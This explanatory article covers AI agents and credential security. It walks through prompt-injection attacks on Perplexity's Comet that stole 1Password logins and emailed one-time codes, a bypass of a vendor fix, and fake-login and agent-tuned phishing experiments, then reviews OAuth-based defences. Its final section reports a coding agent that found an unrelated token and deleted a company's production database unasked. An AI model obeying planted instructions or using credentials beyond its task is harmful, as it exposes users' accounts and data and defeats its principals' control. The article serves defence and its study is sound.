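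Researchers sent a test user a calendar invitation. The part a person would normally see described an ordinary meeting, but the text further down contained instructions for the agent, Comet. The user asked Comet to take care of the invitation and did nothing else. Comet's model read the whole text, failed to separate the user's request from the researchers' instructions, and carried out both as one task.

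The agent opened 1Password's website, where customers can view their vaults. The 1Password browser extension was already unlocked, and by default an unlocked extension signs its owner in to that site automatically. In the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours. The agent found a stored login, revealed the password and opened a web page belonging to the researchers, with the username and password written into the page's address. This gave the researchers the login, because a web server can record every address a browser requests from it. The agent worked in a side panel while the calendar stayed on screen, and Comet then reported that it had dealt with the meeting.

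In a second test, the agent took over the whole 1Password account. A thief who has only the account password can't get in, because signing in to 1Password on a new device normally also requires a Secret Key, a code generated on the customer's device that 1Password can't recover. The agent changed the password to one the researchers had chosen, while the extension filled in the old one. It then copied the account's email address and Secret Key and sent those too.

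The vault's encryption didn't help because the user had already unlocked the vault for convenience. She avoided answering one invitation herself, but nobody checked anything after that, and she could have lost every account in the vault.

Multi-factor authentication on the 1Password account would have stopped the takeover at the last step, when the attacker tried to sign in from another computer. But Zenity Labs notes that it wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading logins from the vault, since the session was already open.

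### Fixes, a bypass and the settings users must change

Zenity reported the vault attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and point out that the agent didn't bypass any of 1Password's controls. The extension still filled in logins only on matching sites, it had no command for exporting a whole vault, and an agent couldn't use it while it was locked.

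That is accurate, but 1Password still bears some responsibility. Site matching offered no protection when the agent went to 1Password's own website, and an attacker who has taken over the account doesn't need an export command. 1Password had also made automatic sign-in the default. Perplexity was probably more responsible, because its agent acted on a stranger's text.

The vault attack is easy to confuse with another one that Zenity (2026) made public on the same day, 3 March. In the other attack, part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series, an invitation led Comet to a file of passwords on the user's computer, and Comet sent out the contents. Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, but Zenity got around the block within four days, and Perplexity had to issue a second fix.

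| | Vault attack | Local-file attack |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 November 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| First measures | 30 January 2026, new settings from 1Password | 23 January 2026, block from Perplexity |
| Bypass | None in Zenity's timeline | 27 January 2026 |
| Later measures | 13 February 2026, several from Perplexity | 11 February 2026, confirmed on 13 February |

The block on local files protects every Comet user automatically. Much of the protection for the vault does not, as The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* also warns. Someone who uses 1Password in Comet has to change these settings:

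- In the 1Password extension, turn off automatic sign-in to 1Password's website.
- In the same extension, turn on the confirmation prompt for logins. It appears in a pop-up that the agent can't see.
- In Comet's assistant settings, add 1Password's website to the list of sites where the agent may not work.

According to Zenity Labs, the site block alone would have prevented the attack, and so would the two 1Password settings together. Zenity considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it works whatever text the agent has read. Perplexity also improved its detection of planted instructions and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. Zenity expects attackers to find wording that gets past the detection, and users may approve the extra requests without reading them.

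Hall and Sen also suggest making the extension lock itself sooner. This gives an attacker less time, but the user has to unlock the vault more often. Redmiles and colleagues found that people tend to stick with their first security setting, so many Comet users have probably never changed the defaults.

### One-time codes in an inbox the agent can read

Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already demonstrated a similar weakness in Comet in August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a test in which a Reddit comment contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account. It then started a new login to that account, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. The user was signed in to Gmail, so the agent opened the inbox, read the code, and posted the address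 and code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

Perplexity was slow to fix this vulnerability completely. Brave reported it on 25 July, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked. But after publishing on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

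A second factor normally protects an account because a thief who has stolen the password doesn't also have the owner's phone or inbox. An agent that can read the inbox removes that separation. Suppose a shop asks for a password and then emails a code. The shop will probably also email the user a reset link if someone says they have forgotten the password. Anyone who can read the user's email can then pass both checks.

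Other second factors are less exposed than emailed codes, though text messages are just as easy to reach if the user reads them on the computer where the agent works. A code from an app on her phone is out of the agent's reach unless she keeps the secret key that generates it in her password vault and the vault is open. Passkeys are the most resistant, because there is no code for the agent to forward. None of these protects an account that is already signed in.

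Brave's method still worked on another company's agent a year later. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, Zenity's researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that a hijacked Claude browser extension could get into accounts with multi-factor authentication by waiting for the emailed codes.

The simplest precaution is to keep the main email account out of the agent's browser. But people connect their email partly so that the agent can finish a login without asking them for the code. If they disconnect it, they have to copy codes by hand again.

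### Pop-ups that ask the agent to log in

In both attacks on Comet, the agent used sessions the user had already opened. An attacker can also show the agent a fake login request and wait for it to type in the login details it has.

For the *LoginTrap* experiments, published in August 2026, researchers at Tongji University copied 80 real web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. To each copy they added a pop-up that made logging in seem necessary to continue. An agent could close the pop-up or click a login button that led to a fake form. The researchers tailored each pop-up to its page, without using the agent's task or knowing which model it ran on.

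The researchers gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products, and included invented personal details with each one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent clicked the fake login button and then entered some of those details in the form.

The researchers tested four models with the open-source agent software Browser Use: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive details in 86%, so an agent that clicked the button usually went on to fill in the form.

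Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the form most consistently at this stage. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. They clicked the false button nearly as readily as the other two, so they apparently gave away less because they were worse at finishing a login. A model that is better at completing tasks can therefore be more dangerous when an attacker sets the task.

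The researchers then kept GPT-4o and changed the agent software around it. The attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89% across three designs and averaged 79%. One design, Skyvern, has a separate component that checks the agent's progress. This component could have caught the unnecessary login, but the researchers suspect it helped the agent complete the form.

With Browser Use, each of the 80 pages produced at least one successful attack with every model. Each page got nine attempts, so even a moderate success rate per attempt could produce this result. If an attack succeeded half the time, all nine attempts would fail on only about one page in 500.

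The 86% applies to agents that already had the sensitive details in their instructions, much like an agent whose user has pasted in her password. With a password manager, site matching should keep the password off a copied page, though the agent could still type in her name, phone number or anything else it knew. Each agent also met the fake page as part of its task, so the figure measures how often agents leak details once they reach such a page, not how often they would reach one in normal use. The models tested are also fairly old by now.

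The researchers also tried adding warnings to the user's task and to the agent's standing instructions, and supervising the agent's actions. These measures reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. The researchers recommend that future defences check whether the task requires a login. For example, an agent looking up a museum's opening hours has no reason to enter a password, however convincing the page is.

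### Phishing emails written for agents

Agents that manage email receive requests for credentials directly. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) studied whether such agents would recognise phishing and how they would respond. The emails used ordinary persuasion without fake system commands. Typically, a supposed colleague asked for a password or access token needed for a task.

For each email, the agent chose an action from a list. Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

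The first six agents detected all the phishing emails taken from public collections and complied with none. Tan and colleagues then used an AI model to revise the instructions for writing new emails. The model based its revisions on how the target agent had responded to earlier versions, and kept a change only if the agent did worse.

The effect of this tuning varied widely by model. Qwen3.7-Plus detected 92% of the unrefined test emails but none of the refined ones, and it complied with 83% of the refined ones. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell from 100% to 45%, though it complied with only 9% of the refined emails. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still detected all the refined emails and complied with none.

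Next, the researchers wrote one general set of instructions for producing phishing emails and tested the emails on nine other agents. Each agent received the same 11 phishing emails and 9 harmless ones.

| Agent's model | Phishing detected (of 11) | Phishing complied with (of 11) | Harmless emails reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
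| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Four of the nine agents detected less than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The test used only 11 phishing emails, so each one changes a rate by nine percentage points. Small differences between agents therefore mean little, but the gap between the top five and the bottom four is too large for the small sample to explain. Several of the weak models are small and cheap, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is also small and did well. A user may not know which model reads her email, and a company that switches to a cheaper one could make her account much less safe without telling her.

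GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 had good results, but each also reported more than half of the harmless emails as phishing. If an agent did this every day, its user would have to search for real messages and might turn the protection off.

Emails that seemed to continue existing work were more likely to get past the agents than emails that used urgency or authority. The correlations were weak, but a further test supported this finding. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appeal to existing work with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every phishing email. People also learn to treat urgency and authority as warning signs, so a calm request about a familiar project may be harder for both people and agents to detect.

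The experiment measured the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted. No agent sent a real secret to anyone, and a working email program might have blocked some of the replies.

### Whether agents are easier to fool than people

These results don't show whether an agent is easier to fool than its user. Tan and colleagues tested no people. The yearly phishing rate in Herley's calculation counts victims among all users, including those who received no convincing fake that year. Qwen-Max's 10 out of 11 is a rate per email, for emails that researchers designed to fool agents, so dividing one rate by the other would be meaningless. A fair comparison would have people and agents manage the same inbox, with the same emails in it.

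Whatever the rates are, attackers have an advantage against agents because they can practise. An attacker can run the same model himself, try many versions of a message and send only the one that works, much as Tan and colleagues' software did. He can't rehearse on a copy of a person, who may also become more careful after a strange email or mention it to a colleague. A message that fools one agent may also fool thousands of others that run on the same model, although such messages worked unevenly across different models.

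### Limiting where the agent can go

Google's design for the agent in Chrome assumes that web pages will sometimes mislead the model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. A separate component determines which sites are relevant to the task. It is not given the pages' contents, so an attacker can't influence it directly by planting text in them.

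Chrome also does not open a web address that the model wrote itself unless it is a known public address, which should rule out any address containing a stolen password.

A second model then checks each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action, but not the unfiltered page, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If not, it rejects the action and the first model must make a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. The checking model has less information than the first, so it may reject a sensible step or approve a harmful one that looks routine.

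The model can't read stored passwords directly, and Chrome asks the user before using Google Password Manager to sign in to a site.

With these rules in place, the vault attack should have failed early, because an agent handling a meeting invitation has no reason to visit 1Password, so Chrome shouldn't open the site. In Brave's test, the agent didn't need Gmail to summarise a Reddit page. But if the user had asked it to log in to a shop that emails codes, Gmail would have been relevant, and the agent could have had the inbox and the shop open during the same task. An attacker's text on the shop's page might then have reached an agent that could read the user's email.

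Chrome's first release also included only part of the design, the list of sites where the agent could act. Parker said Google would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction. If the lists are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping, but wider lists give an attacker more sites to exploit.

SC Media reports that Chrome was the only one of five AI browsers and extensions to do well in Zenity's Black Hat tests. The researchers couldn't reach the user's local files through it and had difficulty sending it to a malicious address. Google was also the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw that Zenity reported. Even so, the researchers got the agent in Chrome to delete servers that a user had rented from Amazon's cloud service. Limiting which sites an agent can use does little to prevent damage on the sites it is allowed to use.

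Users of other browsers can approximate site limits by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no accounts signed in. Chaikin and Sahib think browsers should build in this separation, so that nobody enters agent mode by accident while browsing normally. In a profile without the 1Password extension or a Gmail session, the agent could not have reached the vault or the code.

The separation is hard to keep if the user wants help with her own accounts. To let the agent manage her Google calendar, she has to sign it in to Google, and the same login opens Gmail. She could instead share the calendar with a second Google account and sign the agent in to only that account. This takes some effort to set up, but it keeps the agent out of her main inbox and away from the password-reset links there.

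### How often attacks succeed now

In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5. Prompt injection failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

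The absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. But they aren't a random sample. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, so a new technique could succeed more often.

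Success rates also depend on the setting and on how many times an attacker can try. In February, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that is now outdated. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. An attacker who can send a user any number of invitations is closer to the 200-attempt case than to a single try.

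Even a low success rate matters when many people use the same agent. If one invitation in 1,000 succeeded, an attacker who sent a million would get into 1,000 accounts. Developers can block a message once they recognise it, but the first victims will already have lost their logins.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer's prompt-injection score may not cover emails like those Tan and colleagues used, which contain no planted commands and simply ask for a password. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did well on those emails, but agents built on other models did badly. A user choosing an agent would need to see results for both kinds of attack, and preferably for false login pages like those in *LoginTrap*.

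## Access tokens in place of shared passwords

Access tokens are meant to let an agent act for a user without having her password, and to limit what it can do. The agent can't give away a password it never had, and if its token only lets it read her calendar, an attacker who manipulates it can't use that token to empty her bank account. Most of these tokens rely on OAuth, a system that is almost twenty years old and was developed during an earlier wave of password sharing. OAuth works well when one agent uses one service. It works less well when agents change their plans or pass work to other agents, and it doesn't help on websites that don't issue tokens.

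### Websites that asked for email passwords

Around 2007, social networks often asked new members for their email password. The site logged in, copied the member's address book and offered to invite everyone in it. This saved members a lot of typing, but it gave a site they had just joined full access to their email.

In *Public nuisance #1* (2007), Messina complained that these sites were training people to hand out passwords that also unlocked payment services such as Google Checkout. One reader replied that the practice was popular because it worked well for users, and that any replacement had to be just as simple. The habit had already harmed some people. Benlog's *Bad and Good News on the “just give me your password” front* (2008) describes G-Archiver, a Gmail backup program that emailed out the username and password whenever someone added an account.

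Willison (2007) wondered why Google and Yahoo didn't offer an official interface for address books, since other sites were copying users' contacts anyway. OAuth could have handled permissions for such an interface, but its inventors started with a different problem. According to a history that infominer (2019) copied from Wikipedia, work began in November 2006, when Twitter and the bookmarking site Ma.gnolia wanted to let outside programs use their members' accounts. InfoQ (2008) names Blaine Cook, Chris Messina, Larry Halff and David Recordon as the initiators. Messina called the address-book problem a secondary motive.

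*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version of OAuth in general use today and lists the faults of shared passwords. Shared passwords carry the risks that bank customers now run with agents, and they also prevent the user from cutting off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too.

### How an agent gets permission to read a calendar

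Maria wants an agent to read her calendar every morning and warn her about meetings that clash. If the calendar service supports OAuth, she connects the two like this:

1. The agent opens her browser at the calendar service's login page. The address includes the agent's ID, the scope it wants (reading events) and the page to return to afterwards.
2. Maria logs in as usual. She is on the calendar service's own page, so the agent doesn't receive her password or code.
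3. The service shows a consent screen with the agent's name and the permissions it wants, and she accepts.
4. The service sends her browser back to the agent with a code, a short-lived string that can't open the calendar by itself.
5. The agent sends the code directly to the service and receives an access token, and often a refresh token as well.
6. The agent includes the access token in every request for events. The service checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.
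7. When the access token expires, perhaps after an hour, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one. Maria doesn't have to do anything.
8. To end the arrangement, she removes the agent in her calendar account's settings. This is called revocation, and it leaves her password and her other connected programs alone.

Using a code in step 4 keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might see it. An agent can also protect the code by generating a random secret, sending only a hash of it in step 1, and revealing the secret in step 5. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token without the secret.

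Maria can log in with a passkey, but she should do it in a browser that the agent doesn't control. The consent screen is a web page, and an agent operating a browser already signed in to the calendar could click "Accept" for her.

The first connection takes as many steps as takeover, but she approves a consent screen instead of handing back the browser. After that she has nothing to do for as long as the refresh tokens last, so tokens are nearly as convenient as shared passwords for an agent that checks the same accounts every week. But nobody checks the agent's later visits, and the refresh tokens are now long-lived secrets on the agent company's computers.

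Revocation can also take time to work fully. Some access tokens contain all the information a server needs to check them, so a service may keep accepting a revoked one until it expires. Revocation does not delete the events the agent has already copied.

### A token that names both the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token may identify only Maria. An on-behalf-of token also identifies the agent. Using the fields that Jones and colleagues define, the contents of one could look like this:

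```json
{
  "iss": "calendar-login",
  "aud": "calendar-data",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" },
  "scope": "events.read",
  "exp": 1796630400
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The `sub` ("subject") field identifies the account holder, and `act` ("actor") identifies the agent using the account. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 8 a.m. UTC on 7 December 2026. The issuing server normally signs the token, so the agent can't change `events.read` to a more powerful permission.

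If the agent reads the calendar and then tries to delete a meeting, the service refuses the deletion with either kind of token, and only the log differs.

| Time | Log with a token that names only Maria | Log with a token that names both |
|---|---|---|
| 07:02 | Maria read 14 events | planner-agent, for Maria, read 14 events |
| 07:03 | Maria tried to delete an event (refused) | planner-agent, for Maria, tried to delete an event (refused) |

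With the second log, Maria can show that she didn't attempt the deletion herself, and the service can suspend the agent without locking her out. But the log doesn't show why the agent attempted it. Maria may have asked for it, the model may have misinterpreted her request, or someone may have planted an instruction in an invitation.

To get a token like this, the agent sends the issuing server one token that represents Maria and another that proves its own identity. Jones and colleagues note that if it sends only Maria's, the new token can only let it impersonate her. Many ordinary tokens include an ID for the program that requested them, but South considers this too uninformative to identify an agent. One program may run thousands of agents, and the ID doesn't distinguish between them.

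*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes naming the agent earlier, in the request that leads to the consent screen, so that the user would agree to a particular agent and not just to the application that runs it.

### Tokens stolen from an AI chat service

A token can limit what a thief gets, but most tokens work for anyone who holds them. Businesses that used Drift, an AI chat agent for websites supplied by the software company Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their clients. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift to export those records. Google's threat researchers put the number of organisations affected at more than 700, and the victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

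The thieves then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys, some of which clients had pasted into support requests. Multi-factor authentication didn't stop the exports, because the customers had already passed that check when they connected Drift.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which shut the thieves out of every customer's Salesforce account at once. If Drift had stored passwords instead, those passwords would have had to be changed. But the tokens' permissions were broad enough to copy large parts of a customer database, and a single supplier held tokens for hundreds of companies. A company that connects its accounts to an AI service depends on that service's security as well as its own.

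NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the agent creates a cryptographic key pair and the service ties the token to the public key. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it because he can't sign the statement without the private key.

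DPoP might not have protected Drift's customers. The thieves had got into Drift's cloud systems and could also have taken any private keys stored there in readable form. A key locked in hardware is safer. DPoP also can't prevent prompt injection, because a misled agent still signs its requests with the right key.

### Approval by phone and narrower requests

The consent screen works only if the user is at her browser when the agent needs permission, but an agent working overnight may need more access at two in the morning. South describes a standard for this situation, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the service for permission and includes a short message about what it wants to do. The service notifies the user's phone, and she approves or refuses when she sees it. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other parts of the task. It can ask the service regularly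 whether she has answered (poll), wait for a notice that she has (ping), or have the service send the result directly (push).

CIBA lets the user approve a specific request without returning to her computer. The agent supplies the explanation of that request, though, so a misled agent could send a misleading explanation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that human approval through CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. NIST warns that too many requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking.

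Rich Authorization Requests solve a different problem, which is that scopes come from a fixed list. A bank might offer a scope called `payments.create`, which would let an agent pay anyone any amount. With a rich request, the agent describes the one payment it wants to make:

```json
{
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "900.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "payee": "current landlord"
}
```

The bank can show these details to the customer and issue a token that covers only this payment. If the agent later picks her former landlord from the list of payees, the bank refuses the transfer. If the agent had already chosen the wrong landlord when it made the request, she would at least see his name before approving it. However, she has to approve every payment, while the broad scope needed only one approval.

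### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

OAuth doesn't specify what a service can do or how an agent can request it. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, which provides a common format for both. A service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "list events", and any AI application that follows the protocol can connect to it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory had more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and millions of people used them every day.

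South notes that the protocol's first design had no authentication. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from the 28 July 2026 version and build on OAuth. Authorization is still optional, and servers on the user's own computer take their credentials from the local environment instead. Remote servers that use authorization must follow several rules, each meant to prevent a particular kind of misuse.

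Each token must be for one server. The AI application names that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. The server also must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. If a token worked on any server, a dishonest weather server could use one it received to access the calendar.

An application that connects to many services must also record which authorization server it has chosen before it sends the user to a login page. If the reply carries a different issuer's name, the application must discard it without displaying the error message. This is meant to stop the application from sending one service's code to another.

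An agent's permissions start narrow and grow as it needs more. If an agent with a token for reading files tries to change one, the server rejects the request and returns the name of the extra permission, or scope, the agent needs. The application can then ask the user for a new token. Servers should request every scope an operation needs at once, because repeated interruptions annoy users. To avoid losing earlier permissions, the application must combine the new scopes with those it has already requested, so an agent that needed to edit a single file in March may still have permission to edit files in December.

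The July version also discourages a registration method that lets any program sign up automatically. South had criticised that method for creating anonymous clients with no link to a real developer. Under the preferred method, an application's ID is a web address where it publishes its details, so a service can at least see whose site it is dealing with.

Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that none of the version's six authorization changes is new to OAuth. They mainly specify how to use existing methods when one application deals with many servers over a long task. The rules still use bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it at its intended server until it expires.

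MCP also covers only part of the connection between the agent and the calendar when the server belongs to someone other than the calendar service. The agent has a token for the MCP server, but the server needs its own access to the calendar, and South found no standard way to arrange this. Maria might revoke the agent's access to the server but leave the server's access to her calendar in place.

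Employees may not see a consent screen. Anthropic lets a company's administrator approve a connector once, and staff then have access from their first login. This saves staff nearly all the effort and leaves the decision to someone who may understand the permissions better, but one careless approval can affect the whole company.

### Missing interfaces and broad scopes

Open banking led many banks to issue tokens for account data, but Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* that online shops lack a standard way to let an agent buy things within limits the customer has set.

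Kim and Kim built a test website to show what this could look like. The user chooses which of her data each agent may see and how much to trust it. A separate server gives the agent a temporary key. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random 32-digit number from the website and returns the result, which proves that it has the key without revealing it. In their example, a highly trusted agent has to log in again after two hours, and one with low trust after five minutes. The user doesn't share a password or copy a code. But a shop would have to rebuild its login to offer this. Until then, customers who want an agent to order something have to let it sign in as them.

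As with Muse at a bank, an agent that can also operate a browser isn't limited to what its token allows. If Maria lets her agent use a browser where she is signed in to the calendar, it can delete meetings there even if its token doesn't allow that.

Even where tokens are available, their scopes are often wider than the task requires. An agent that copies dates from emails into a calendar needs only to read the email and write to the calendar. Jones and colleagues explain that a token requested for several services effectively carries every requested scope at each service. If both services use scopes called "read" and "write", a single token for this task also lets the agent read the calendar and change or send email. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

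A narrow token is still a good defence against planted instructions. The invitation that Zenity's researchers used against Comet could also mislead Maria's agent, but an agent with only her read-only calendar token and no browser couldn't open her password vault.

### Plans that change and chains of agents

Maria gives her consent before the agent has worked out how to do the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from confidential records. It may decide only after it has started whether to process the records itself or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records doesn't include permission to share them with another company. But the token only controls access to the records, and the server that issued it can't track where the contents go after the agent has read them.

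Delays cause a similar problem. The assistant may queue a message while the user still approves of it, and the message may go out after she has changed her mind. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems should check permission both when the agent requests an action and again when the action takes effect. This would stop the queued message, but every service along the way would have to track changes to approvals.

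It gets harder to establish who authorized what when agents hire other agents. If Maria's planner asks a travel agent to book a trip, and the travel agent asks a hotel agent to reserve a room, the hotel's token can list all of them by nesting one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" }
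    }
  }
}
```

The hotel can read the whole history, but under Jones and colleagues' standard it may consider only Maria and the hotel agent when it decides whether to allow the booking. The earlier agents are listed only for information, so if the hotel distrusts the travel agent in the middle, it can't use this list to refuse the booking. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating such a list from one exchange to the next.

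Permissions should also shrink each time one agent delegates to another. If Maria allowed $300 for a room, the hotel agent shouldn't be able to spend $500. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no deployed standard for checking a chain of steps. Until there is one, a user is safer with an agent that does the work itself, or that asks her before passing her permissions to another company's agent.

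### How far the standards have got

NIST began asking about agents' identity in February 2026 with a concept paper. It accepted comments until 2 April, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. NIST received more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which are for organisations in general, not only those that use agents.

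*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, the most specific result for agents so far. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to try, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

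NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of these goals. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received many proposals for agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after about six months unless someone renews it, so a draft does not show industry agreement. Thilina and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026. McGuinness's April version, on consistent use of the `act` field, was due to expire on 1 November. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, so it may have a better chance of adoption than a single-author draft. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026)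 tries to rely on existing methods and adds no new token fields.

The proposals differ on how much has to change. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents need a new design, because proving which agent is acting doesn't make its behavior predictable. NIST and Tabata would rather build on OAuth and related standards. For an agent that reads one calendar, NIST and Tabata seem right, since OAuth already hides the password, limits access and lets the user withdraw it. Otsuka and colleagues have the better case for chains of agents that belong to different companies, where even the proposed fixes are still drafts.

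## Coding agents that use keys they were not given

A narrow access token limits an agent only while the agent uses that token. Coding agents work among a developer's files, where they may come across other keys with broader permissions. In April 2026, one found such a key and used it to delete a company's main database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything and no attacker had misled it. Many developers leave keys where an agent can read them. Newer models seem much less likely to use keys they find, but it is safer to keep keys where agents can't read them.

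### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them.

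The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed a key for that, so it searched and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the live customer database and its recent backups. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

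On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

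### The agent, the token and the delete command

The agent made the first mistake. It could have interrupted Crane to report the mismatch and waited for his answer. When he asked why it hadn't, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating such details skeptically because they come from the chatbot itself. A model can write a plausible explanation of an action even if it doesn't match what led to the action.

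The agent also quoted one of its rules, which told it never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limits.

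The token's broad access was a separate problem. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it could do anything in the account, and he says Railway gave no warning of this. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company offered narrower tokens but concedes that the easiest route produced one with more access than the job required.

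Crane overstates the case when he writes that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, though this doesn't limit what a token can do within that environment. If the domains belonged to the live system, as seems likely, a project token for the live environment could probably have deleted the live database too.

A Railway customer, dimau, later asked for a read-only token in an undated forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the kind of safeguard that had just failed at PocketOS. In August, a rival platform, Qovery (2026), introduced tokens that developers can limit to specific actions. Qovery pointed out that a token that can modify an environment can often delete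 it too.

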